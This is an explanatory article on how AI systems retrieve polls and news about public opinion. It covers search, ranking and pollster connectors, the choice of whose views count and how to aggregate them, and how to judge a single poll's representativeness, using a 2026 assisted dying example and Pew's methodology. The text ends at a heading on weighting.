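# Source Selection and Representativeness When AI Systems Are Fed Polls and News

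## How polls and news reach a deployed AI system

An AI system that answers questions about public opinion needs evidence of what people currently think, which it can get from polls, news reports and public statements. The sources a deployed system can retrieve make up its opinion feed. Retrieval means fetching documents or data while answering, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. Source selection covers all the decisions about what the feed includes. These decisions largely determine whether the feed is representative, meaning that its distribution of views matches that of the target population, the people whose views it should reflect. Someone who asks such a system what the country thinks usually gets a short paragraph with a figure or two, and cannot see most of the selection behind it.

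Training alone can't supply current opinion, because developers train a model on text collected up to a cut-off date and release it months later. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended seven months before its release. The researchers also asked a language model, without retrieval, what share of the vote each US presidential candidate would win in each state. For 2020, which was in the training data, the average error was under half a percentage point. For 2024, the same procedure gave Kamala Harris 303 electoral votes and a win in 95% of simulations. The paper was finished the day before the vote, which Donald Trump won. The form of the output did not distinguish the 2024 guess from the remembered 2020 result.

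### One question, followed through a system

Suppose someone in Britain asks an AI assistant in mid-September 2026, "What do people in this country now think about assisted dying?" The subject is in the news because the MP Lauren Edwards has reintroduced a failed bill, and its second reading was on 11 September.

The model first either starts a search or answers from training. In the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to software developers, the model itself normally makes this choice. *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists recent events and current statistics among the things that trigger a search, and established facts among those that don't. A question about public opinion on assisted dying could fit either category. The level of support is a statistic that changes, but a model can also produce "most Britons support it" from years of old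 polls without searching. Whoever configures the deployed system is its operator, which may be the company that built the model or a business that runs it. The operator can influence the choice through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question.

If the model searches, it reduces the user's sentence to a query of a few keywords. In Anthropic's example, a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon becomes "claude shannon birth date" without losing anything. The choice of keywords matters more in the assisted dying debate because the two sides use different terms. Pollsters and news agencies mostly write "assisted dying", while opponents mostly write "assisted suicide". A query that uses one of these phrases will presumably favour pages that use it too. Anthropic puts single-fact questions at one to three searches and comparative research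 at ten or more, so a system that treats "what do people think" as a single-fact question may rest its answer on one choice of words.

The query then goes to a search index, the search provider's stored and sorted copy of the web pages it has collected. If a page isn't in the index, because the provider never collected it or the publisher blocked the attempt, it can't reach the answer by this route. The search provider may not be the model's developer. According to Microsoft's *Web search*, OpenAI models that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud search through Bing. Anthropic lets an organisation that runs its desktop application pick the search service. So the same model can receive different pages for the same question depending on where it runs.

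Ranking orders the results, and the order could matter a great deal for this question. Four pages that were on the open web by mid-September illustrate why.

- Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026) reports a poll of British adults aged 16 to 75, which the firm ran on 28–31 August with the Press Association, a news agency. Support in principle was two in three, though it varied with the circumstances.
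- Fox (2026), in *Third of public back assisted dying law only with more palliative funding*, wrote for the Press Association, almost certainly about the same poll. Six in ten supported the bill's return to Parliament, but the headline went to the third who wanted the law changed only alongside more money for end-of-life care.
- LifeNews' *UK Poll* (2026), a piece by the campaign group Right to Life UK, ran under a headline in which 82% want Parliament to "reject assisted suicide". By the article's own opening lines, those 82% had agreed that Parliament should first make sure nobody would feel driven to assisted suicide for want of care and support. A person can agree with that and still favour legalisation.
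- Christian Today's *Huge poll shows no public desire for assisted suicide*, from June, covers a poll of more than 10,000 people and presents it as evidence of limited support for reviving the failed bill.

A reader with all four could reasonably conclude that most people accept the principle, that many attach conditions, and that neither finding shows how enthusiastic they are about a particular bill. A system that relies on whichever page ranks first is liable to report just one of these findings as what Britain thinks.

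An AI system can find a page without reading all of it. OpenAI's *Web search* describes reasoning models that can open a page and search for words within it, and a setting that controls how much text from the results the model receives. With Anthropic's newer tools, Claude writes and runs a short program that filters the search results before any of them enter the model's working context. This saves computation, but it can also remove a sentence about who took part in a poll, or about the exact question, before the model has processed it.

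The citations cover even fewer sources. OpenAI's tool lists every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites, but an application gets the full list only if its builder requests it. The assistant could read the campaign group's article, take a little of its framing, and cite only Ipsos. Its answer also depends on how it summarizes a source. "Two-thirds of Britons support assisted dying" and "support depends heavily on safeguards" are both defensible summaries of the same page. Researchers have tested several of these steps through audits, in which outsiders put many questions to a system and record what it retrieves, cites and says.

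### What the percentages rest on

Every figure above comes from a sample. The pollster questions some people and uses their answers to estimate those of the whole population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Many online polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys.

The margin of error measures how far a poll result is likely to differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. Suppose 650 of 1,000 people drawn at random support a change in the law. The usual margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/1000}$, or about three percentage points, so the range is 62% to 68%. A range calculated this way contains the true figure in about 19 samples out of 20.

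The margin of error doesn't measure how representative a sample is. If those 1,000 people all came from one hospice charity's mailing list, the formula would still give three points, but the estimate might be off by twenty. Polling 10,000 people reduces the margin to about one point but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample or a leading question. The Ipsos poll has a smaller limitation of this kind. It left out people over 75, who have an obvious stake in the subject, so its results don't cover all British adults.

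### Three routes into the feed

Open web search, the route described so far, gives an AI system recent material that anyone can check, but it mixes pollsters' own reports with press rewrites and text written by campaigns.

A second route is a collection of documents chosen in advance, which is the only place the system searches. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) describes such a system, built for research from 97,221 interviews conducted between 2017 and 2022 for the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. A language model first summarised each respondent's answers on topics such as religion, migration and trust. To predict how a person with a given profile would answer a new question, the system fetched the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic details, re-ranked them, and passed the best matches to the model. On six regional surveys it beat the alternatives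 tested, including telling the model to play a person from that country. A collection like this keeps campaign material out, but it can be out of date. The survey is run about every five years, and the newest interview in this collection predates the 2026 bill by about four years.

The third route is a connector, which lets an AI system query an outside database directly. Pollsters build theirs on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard developed by Anthropic that lets a model select and call a database's search functions during a conversation.

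Morning Consult, an American polling firm, offers a connector for Claude and ChatGPT. Its functions turn a plain-language question into data, run database queries on the result, search the list of survey questions, and explain how the firm calculates its scores. An organisation needs a paid account with the firm, an administrator has to switch the connector on, and each user has to sign in. Users can reach only what their organisation's subscription covers, which includes shared data on brands, consumers, industries and the economy, plus any research the organisation has commissioned. Oladipupo reports in *How Brands Are Putting Morning Consult’s AI Connector to Work* that the underlying database holds more than 100 million interviews from 48 countries, with 30,000 new surveys a day.

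YouGov, a British firm, followed with an announcement that Insurance Edge's *AI Tools & Tech* (2026) carried on 30 June. YouGov gives its data-integration clients access to Profiles, its database of audience characteristics, and to their own custom research, and plans to add its brand-tracking product. The data come from an opt-in panel of more than 30 million people in 49 markets, who earn points for taking surveys. YouGov describes the data passing through the connector as aggregated, and Daily Research News Online notes that clients who want individual responses use separate exports. Research Live's *YouGov makes data available to AI applications* lists the intended users as AI engineers, data scientists, model builders and corporate research teams.

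So the person asking about assisted dying on an ordinary consumer account would get nothing from either connector. Even a paying client would get an answer only if the firm had asked the question and the subscription included it, and that answer would come from only one pollster.

A connector does add detail that news reports tend to omit. Morning Consult's returns sample sizes and methodology notes with the results, but the AI tool writes the analysis. In Oladipupo's demonstration, a report on the skincare brand Olay, net purchase consideration among women aged 18 to 29 rose 21 points in a quarter, on samples of 55 to 77. A simple percentage from samples that small has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points, and a net score, which subtracts one percentage from another, usually has a wider one. The generated summary warned about the small samples, but a different model or prompt might have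 reported the increase without the warning.

### Who chooses, and what can drop out

| Who | What they choose | What can drop out of the assisted dying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Whom to question, the wording, which results to release | People over 75; any question about conditions |
| Publisher | Which polls to cover, which figure leads, whether AI companies may use the text | The two-in-three figure, or the whole article |
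| Search provider | Which pages to index and how to rank them | Whatever ranks too low for the model to read |
| Developer | How it trains the model to search and cite; the default search service and text limits | Long pages, method notes, opened pages that earn no citation |
| Operator | The system prompt, the connectors, and any domain filter (a setting that permits or forbids retrieval from named websites) | A particular outlet, or every outlet not on a list |
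| Model | Whether to search, the query, the pages to open, the figures to repeat | Polls that use the other side's vocabulary |
| User | The wording of the question, whether to open the links | Context that a follow-up question would have brought out |

One company can fill several rows. Google, for example, is both the developer and the search provider when Gemini answers through Google Search. According to Google, the model determines whether a search would help, writes the queries and composes the cited answer. The user has the fewest options, because the other six parties have already made their choices by the time a link appears.

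### Reporting opinion and acting on it

A system can use an opinion feed in two ways. It can report a finding, such as that about two in three Britons support legalising assisted dying in principle. It can also adjust its own conduct to the finding, for instance by discussing assisted dying more freely, or with fewer cautions, once polls show that the public approves. A faulty poll would probably be harder to spot in the second case, because a user can check a reported figure against its source, but a change in manner comes without a citation.

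No developer appears to have documented a deployed system that makes the second kind of adjustment automatically. The closest documented process is at OpenAI, where people make the decisions. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, to rank four responses to each of a set of contentious prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI then tried an automated loop in which a model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. Staff reviewed the drafts, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting some. OpenAI acknowledged that the sample was small for a world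 population and that requiring participants to read English had skewed it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the same arrangement in general terms, with public feedback as one input among several and a broad group of staff approving the final text.

ValuesRAG is a small test of the second use, since the survey answers it retrieves shift the model's own answers towards those of a population. Freedman (2026) proposes a fuller version in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. The system learns a handful of dimensions along which people's preferences differ and describes each person by a set of weights on them. A "jury" of these modelled people then votes on candidate responses. When society's values change, the operator asks a new group of people a small subset of the original questions and fits only their weights, which takes far less work than retraining.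 Freedman tested the idea on simulated annotators with invented 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century values, and found that the choice of jurors could substantially change the outcome. The proposal leaves better ways of choosing jurors to future work, so representativeness remains a problem, now for the jury rather than the polls.

The case for feeding polls and news to an AI system is that a system with fixed values may hold a society to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models that risk. In its simulation each person has values $V$, and an assistant keeps a running estimate of them, $M$, which it updates by $M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t)$. If values drift at a steady speed $v$, the estimate eventually trails them by $v/\lambda$, which is ten steps' worth of change when $\lambda = 0.1$. The assistant also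 pulls the person back towards that outdated estimate, with a force $\alpha(M-V)$. When $\alpha$ stayed fixed, the simulations suggested that people would get stuck with values that no longer suited their circumstances, and the researchers favour alignment that adapts.

Their assistant learns from its own user and reads no polls, so applying the result to an opinion feed is an inference. But the same effect would plausibly occur there. If many people consulted a system that adjusted itself to public opinion, later polls would partly measure the system's own influence on respondents.

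## Deciding whose values to measure and what counts as evidence of them

Ipsos left the over-75s out of its headline figure on assisted dying. An AI system that repeats this figure as what "people in this country" think adopts that decision, whether or not its operator considered the over-75s. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that every system guided by public views rests on decisions like this one.

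Baum examined a popular proposal in AI ethics that a system should learn and follow the combined ethical views of society, so that its designers don't impose their own. But society has many possible combined views, and which one a system follows depends on three choices. Baum calls them standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them into one). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because the choices determine how the AI would reach an answer. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites Baum for the conclusion that procedures for combining views seem unable to settle these deeper questions.

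The ordinary settings of an opinion feed affect standing (whose views count), measurement and aggregation. A country filter on the search tool determines part of standing, admitting polls but not social media posts affects how views are measured, and an instruction to "report the majority view" affects how they are combined. If a system only reports opinion, an accurate label removes much of the difficulty, since "two in three Britons aged 16 to 75" is true as it stands. If the system adjusted its own conduct to the figure, it would be treating those people as entitled to shape that conduct, which a label wouldn't justify. This analysis of opinion feeds is an inference, since Baum's examples are mostly self-driving cars and chatbots that learn from the people around them.

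### Candidate populations

Most pollsters survey the adults of one country by default. Census figures give the number of adults by age, sex and region, so pollsters can check their samples against them. The default excludes children, and Baum puts the under-15s at about a quarter of humanity. Leaving them out can skew results. For example, young people are generally more accepting of LGBT people.

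Voters are the right population for an election forecast, although the pollster has to estimate who will turn out. They are harder to justify as the population for a poll on assisted dying, because the law also applies to people in Britain who never vote or have no right to.

A system's users are the easiest population to measure because the operator already has their ratings and conversations. They also have some claim to be heard, since they read the system's answers. But measuring only users leaves out other people the system affects. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. It may travel faster than is good for anyone else, and people outside the car are exposed to its pollution without having a say. In one study Baum cites, programming alone changed a self-driving vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

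One approach is to ask the people affected, which for assisted dying would include people with terminal illnesses, disabled people, relatives and doctors. An ordinary national poll can't show what such groups think. If one adult in a hundred had a terminal illness, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such people, too few to report separately. There is also no neutral list of who is affected, and the two sides of the debate would probably write different ones.

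For a company whose product is sold nearly everywhere, the natural population to measure is all of humanity, but no poll covers everyone. Baum also considers future generations, animals and AI systems. Future people and animals can't answer a questionnaire, so they could enter a feed only through proxies, living people who state a view on their behalf.

None of these populations suits every purpose. If the user names a population, the system should look for evidence about it. When the evidence will guide the system's own conduct, a reasonable starting point is the adult residents of the place where it operates, plus a separate sample of the people who bear the consequences. The hardest choice to defend is using the operator's own customers because their data are already available.

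### Counting countries or counting people

Suppose a system serves three countries, with 1,000 million, 100 million and 10 million people. Support for some policy is 30% in the largest, 60% in the middle one and 90% in the smallest. If each country counts equally, average support is

$$\frac{30 + 60 + 90}{3} = 60\%.$$

If each person counts equally, it is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1000 + 0.6 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 10}{1000 + 100 + 10} = \frac{369}{1110} \approx 33\%.$$

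Both calculations are correct and use the same interviews and answers. Counting people equally lets the largest country decide the result almost alone. Even if everyone in the two smaller countries came to support the policy, the figure would rise only to 37%. Counting countries equally protects the small ones, but it gives one resident of the smallest as much say as 100 residents of the largest. Baum notes that the US Senate is a compromise of this kind, with two senators per state regardless of population.

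An operator can end up with the 60% figure without deciding to count countries equally. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each of three countries and a system averages all 3,000 answers, each country counts the same regardless of its population. This error is easy to make with large international surveys because they don't draw their samples in proportion to population. To count people equally, a system that combines the raw answers needs to weight each country's average by its share of the total population.

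Some systems count messages rather than countries or people. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, quickly picked up obscenities from a vocal minority who kept coming back. Baum calls this principle "vote early and often". *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) later examined deliberate attempts to influence an AI by shifting the aggregate values it learns from.

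Counting every person once still doesn't guarantee an answer. Take three equally large groups with invented views on the assisted dying bill:

- One wants the bill now, would accept it later with more money for palliative care, and likes the present law least.
- Another wants the bill only with the extra money, and would otherwise keep the present law.
- The last wants to keep the present law, but if the law must change would rather have the plain bill than the costlier one.

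Two of the three groups prefer the plain bill to the funded one, two prefer the funded bill to the present law, and two prefer the present law to the plain bill. Three honest polls, each comparing two options, would therefore find majorities that form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of mild-looking conditions. One of them is that the collective choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

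More detailed poll responses can help. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory now covers approvals, grades and judgments about propositions as well as rankings. If the poll also recorded how strongly people felt, a strong preference in one group might outweigh a faint one in another. But someone would then have to compare strength of feeling between people, and Baum observes that many people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. A person who thinks killing is always wrong and a person who thinks the state may never dictate how they die would both report infinitely strong preferences.

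Any single figure also hides the disagreement behind it. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six language models on real answers to an international values survey from people in 14 countries, then had the models answer as people with given nationalities and backgrounds. Every model matched real respondents more closely after tuning, but the answers of simulated people from different countries became much more alike. On a measure of these differences, real people score 37.9, the untuned models scored at least 17.5, and the tuned models all scored below 11. When asked how often they attend religious services, the tuned models tended to give the most common answer, which only 39% of real respondents had given. This effect came from training rather than retrieval, but an operator who scored a feed-driven system on how closely it matched typical opinion would presumably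 reward the same convergence on common answers.

### Whether a poll answer is a value

Different ways of measuring the same person's values can give different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future, some based on behaviour and some on surveys. The estimated rates ran from −6% a year, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Some of that range reflects what was at stake in each study, but Baum attributes much of it to the procedures used. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would go fast if it followed a record of her driving and slower if it followed her answers to a questionnaire about how she ought to drive, and either could be taken as her real view. An opinion feed contains mostly the questionnaire kind of evidence.

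A more basic worry is that the respondent may have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the correlations were low on several issues, and that many people answered almost at random. Converse concluded that these people had no settled attitude to measure. They answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. This problem is probably not severe for "Should assisted dying be legal?", because Britons have argued about that for years, but it probably is for a question about which official should approve each case.

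Sociologists also objected to counting all opinions equally. Herbert Blumer argued in 1948 that polls treat society as a collection of separate individuals whose opinions all weigh the same. He thought that opinion that has any effect forms as groups with unequal influence argue with one another, and that a legislator has to know which groups hold a view and how much they care. Blumer accepted that polls suit elections, where people do act separately and every vote counts once. Pierre Bourdieu, in a lecture of the early 1970s published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, disputed the assumptions that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that everyone agrees on which questions deserve asking. The last assumption is the most troublesome for an opinion feed, because a system can retrieve answers only to questions that somebody paid to ask, and campaign groups have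 paid for some of the questions on assisted dying.

Pollsters and survey researchers have replied to most of this. George Gallup proposed in 1947 that a poll should first ask whether people had heard of an issue, then let them describe it in their own words, then put the yes-or-no question, and finally ask the reasons for their answer and how strongly they felt. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse had found came from vague questions rather than from people having no opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro later added that random answers largely cancel out in a big sample, so collective opinion can be steady and sensible even when many individuals waver. Gallup defended giving every opinion equal weight on democratic grounds, since polls let people without a lobby be heard between elections. Equal weighting seems right for AI systems too. Blumer may well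 have described accurately how policy gets made, but a system that weighted opinions by influence would amplify the people who already had it.

The political scientist James Fishkin accepts Converse's finding but measures opinion differently. In a deliberative poll, organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. The second result estimates what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issue. It is better evidence of considered values than a snap answer, but it describes people who have deliberated, which the wider public hasn't. The result depends heavily on the organisers' choice of briefing papers, and the method costs too much to use for most questions. Baum also doubts that group reflection reliably improves people's ethics, given groupthink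 and favouritism towards one's own side. A system that retrieves a deliberative poll should therefore label it as one and not average it with ordinary polls.

Ghafouri and colleagues add evidence from the data that developers use to shape AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's replies, and training steers the model towards replies like those they rated highly. The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations and ratings from people around the world, a fifth of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, over a third did. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear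 reactor 100 and a rewording of it 0.

The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which identical material received different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences the person had formed on the spot, four to be mistakes in doing the task, and one to be a real but unsettled view. Since they picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

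The most important finding for polls is that the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned one way. The less consistent half scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could be mechanical, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern carries over to polls, though, it weakens the argument that random answers cancel out. Demographic and ideological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that a sample matches known population figures, would do little to help. It also isn't obvious that a pollster should drop inconsistent respondents. That would mean deciding whose values count, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out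 produces better models.

### Slow surveys of values and fast polls on issues

Issue polls take days and cover whatever is in the news, while surveys of values take years and cover subjects on which people are less likely to change their minds, such as religion, family and trust. The World Values Survey, which supplied the interviews for ValuesRAG, is one of the most widely used. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, its seventh wave (2017–2022) covered 66 countries and territories, with just under 1,500 people in each on average. European Values Study's *New dataset versions* dates the final update to April 2024, when the survey added interviews from Uzbekistan and from India, conducted in 2023. A system built on an earlier copy would therefore have no data from India, the world's most populous country. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned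 to finish it in 2026.

These surveys appeal to developers who want a system to follow lasting values rather than the week's headlines. But it is hard to infer from people's general values what they will prioritize in a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave standard values questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. When two values competed in a situation, a person's questionnaire predicted which one they had ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had translated people's situational values into the questionnaire's categories, which may have weakened the measured connection. But people's priorities also varied by subject. Conformity outranked self-direction on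 questions of law and justice, while self-direction ranked far higher on personal life choices.

Their results also count against treating a national average as a country's values. Demographic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' measure). What people personally endorsed also differed from what they believed their community expected. News reports and official statements are probably better evidence of those expectations than of private views.

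A recent poll is better evidence of what people think about a specific and familiar choice, such as whether Parliament should pass the assisted dying bill. A slower survey of general values might establish that Britons prize personal freedom, but many people who prize it also want safeguards. Such surveys are better for comparing countries on the same question, tracing change over decades, and providing background where nobody has run a relevant poll. They are also a useful check on sudden shifts in opinion. If support for something jumps ten points in the week after a shocking news story, a system that adjusts its conduct to public opinion has good reason to wait and see whether the change lasts. On an unfamiliar technical question, neither source may be very useful, and it is accurate to report that most people have no settled view.

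### How developers and researchers have sampled the public

A third of the participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study were in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Each participant ranked responses to between five and 20 prompts and could explain the rankings in their own language. Agreement with the Model Spec averaged 80%. It was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may also overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because the model that applied it had been trained on human preference data before the study, and OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

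LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand account, describes what OpenAI did with the disagreements. OpenAI adopted a clarification that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also substantially supported political content tailored to particular recipients, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. They favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred pending more research. OpenAI explained in general terms that participants had judged single prompts without weighing wider effects such as mass political persuasion. In Baum's terms this is a point about standing, because the exercise had participants judge as someone requesting a political message and left out the perspective of people who would receive thousands of them.

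Rankings are also ambiguous evidence of values. Yao and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring one reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to capture the reasons directly, using criteria that participants had written and rated, such as "avoid endorsing sexist stereotypes". The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict, and a core version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible.

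On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant's criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context. The core version has no religious context, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. Even the full version's score depends on a debatable formula, which multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by sixteen people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person.

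To test the scores, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked fresh responses. The scores predicted which response an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's averaged ordering about 75% of the time. Scores that estimate the average well can therefore be rather poor at predicting any one person's preferences.

People who describe what they want in their own words agree on less. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short statements by PRISM participants in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included, so a poll reporting that half the public wants truthful AI would combine several different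 demands. Participants gave the answers that came to mind first, so someone who left out privacy may still care about it.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, changed who supplies the ratings. Sortition is selection by lottery, which organisers of citizens' assemblies combine with quotas so that the assembly resembles the population. The researchers started from 1,394 PRISM raters and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet them all had 145 members. They drew one such panel and trained a model only on its ratings. For a second model they kept everyone's ratings, but multiplied each person's influence by $\pi_i$, that person's chance of selection in the lottery. If $L_i$ is the training error on person $i$'s ratings and $k$ is the panel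 size, the average error over all the panels that the lottery might draw is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

which is exactly what the second model minimises. The weighted version therefore stands in for every possible panel at once.

The researchers tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They generated 3,000 questions from the principles, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they fit the principles. The panel-trained model beat a model trained on the whole pool in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in 52.0%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

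The gap between those two results is a reason for caution. If weighting reproduces the average panel, the single panel's much larger advantage may be partly due to chance in who was selected. It may also be partly due to repeated training on a smaller set of ratings, although the ranking of the models held when the researchers shortened the training to compensate. Using an AI judge adds some uncertainty too. The panel matched US adults on seven characteristics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, with 27 in Britain and the rest elsewhere, so its success can't show that it held American views. Sana and colleagues note that averaging over several panels would reduce the role of chance, but their main experiments used one.

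## Checking whether a single poll represents the public

Sana and colleagues selected raters who matched US adults on seven characteristics, but most lived outside the United States. An ordinary poll can be unrepresentative in a less obvious way if it includes the right shares of women, graduates and pensioners but the wrong share of people who support the policy or candidate it asks about. A person or AI system judging a single poll needs to know whom the pollster could invite, who answered, how the pollster weighted the answers, what the question was, and whether the respondents were real people.

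Established pollsters usually cover most of this in a methodology statement. A good one to practise on is at the end of *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew surveyed 3,554 US adults on 6–12 July 2026 and found that 34% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. News stories rarely reproduce the methodology statement, so a system that retrieves only a story about the poll has very little to check.

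### Whom the pollster could invite

Pew covers this under the headings "Panel recruitment" and "Sample design". All the respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a group that Pew surveys repeatedly. Since 2018 Pew has recruited members by post, drawing households at random from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It sends each household a letter with an incentive enclosed and selects the adult whose birthday comes next, which stops the household's keenest survey-taker from volunteering. For the July survey Pew invited 4,173 panel members. It included extra Asian adults, young voters and Hispanic voters to get more precise figures for those groups, then weighted the responses to restore the groups' true proportions.

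The same headings show who could not take part. Pew's target population is adults living outside institutions, which leaves out prisoners and nursing-home residents. The interviews were in English and Spanish only. People who don't take surveys online could answer by telephone, and 126 respondents did.

With an opt-in panel, nobody can calculate a given person's chance of being invited, because members sign themselves up. People who never join panels have no chance of being invited, and weighting can't add their answers to the data. The pollster has to assume that members think like non-members of the same age, sex, education and so on. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for many questions, but it is less plausible for questions about trust in institutions or internet use, because both probably influence who signs up.

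The phrase "nationally representative" doesn't show that a poll's respondents were chosen at random, because pollsters also use it for opt-in samples that match the census on a few characteristics. The words to look for are "randomly selected", which Pew uses along with "nationally representative" to describe the adults on its panel.

### Who answered

Pew gives two response rates. Of the 4,173 panel members it invited, 85% responded. The cumulative response rate is 3%, which also accounts for people who never responded to recruitment and people who later left the panel. An AI system searching the page for "response rate" could easily report the 85%, which comes first and looks much better. The 3% is more informative, because people who ignored the recruitment letter are missing from the poll just as members who skipped the July survey are.

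How much harm a 3% rate does depends on who the 3% are. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises because the people who answer a poll differ from those who don't on the matter asked about. To see what determines it, give each person $i$ in the population an opinion $y_i$, which is 1 for support and 0 otherwise, and a chance $p_i$ of ending up among the respondents. A bar marks an average over the whole population. People with a higher chance turn up more often, so in a large sample the share of supporters among respondents is

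$$\frac{\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{\overline{py}}{\bar{p}}.$$

Subtracting true support, $\bar{y}$, gives the bias:

$$\frac{\overline{py}}{\bar{p}} - \bar{y} = \frac{\overline{py} - \bar{p}\,\bar{y}}{\bar{p}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, y)}{\bar{p}}.$$

Nonresponse bias is the covariance between people's chance of responding and their opinion, divided by the mean chance of responding. It is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if opinion is unrelated to responding, even when the response rate is only 3%. A falling response rate does not create bias by itself. If everyone's chance of responding halved, the covariance and the mean would both halve, and the bias would stay the same.

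A low response rate leaves more room for bias. The bias equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference in support between those who did and those who didn't. If that difference is 20 points, the bias is 3 points at a response rate of 85% and more than 19 points at a rate of 3%.

Pollsters rarely know how respondents differ from nonrespondents, because the nonrespondents didn't answer. According to *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, assessing nonresponse bias typically requires either an outside source accurate enough to compare against or detailed records on everyone in the original sample. With such records, analysts can compare respondents with nonrespondents, or early respondents with late ones, on the theory that people who needed several reminders resemble those who never replied. A poll's methodology statement seldom includes enough information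 for an outsider to make these comparisons.

### How the pollster weighted the answers

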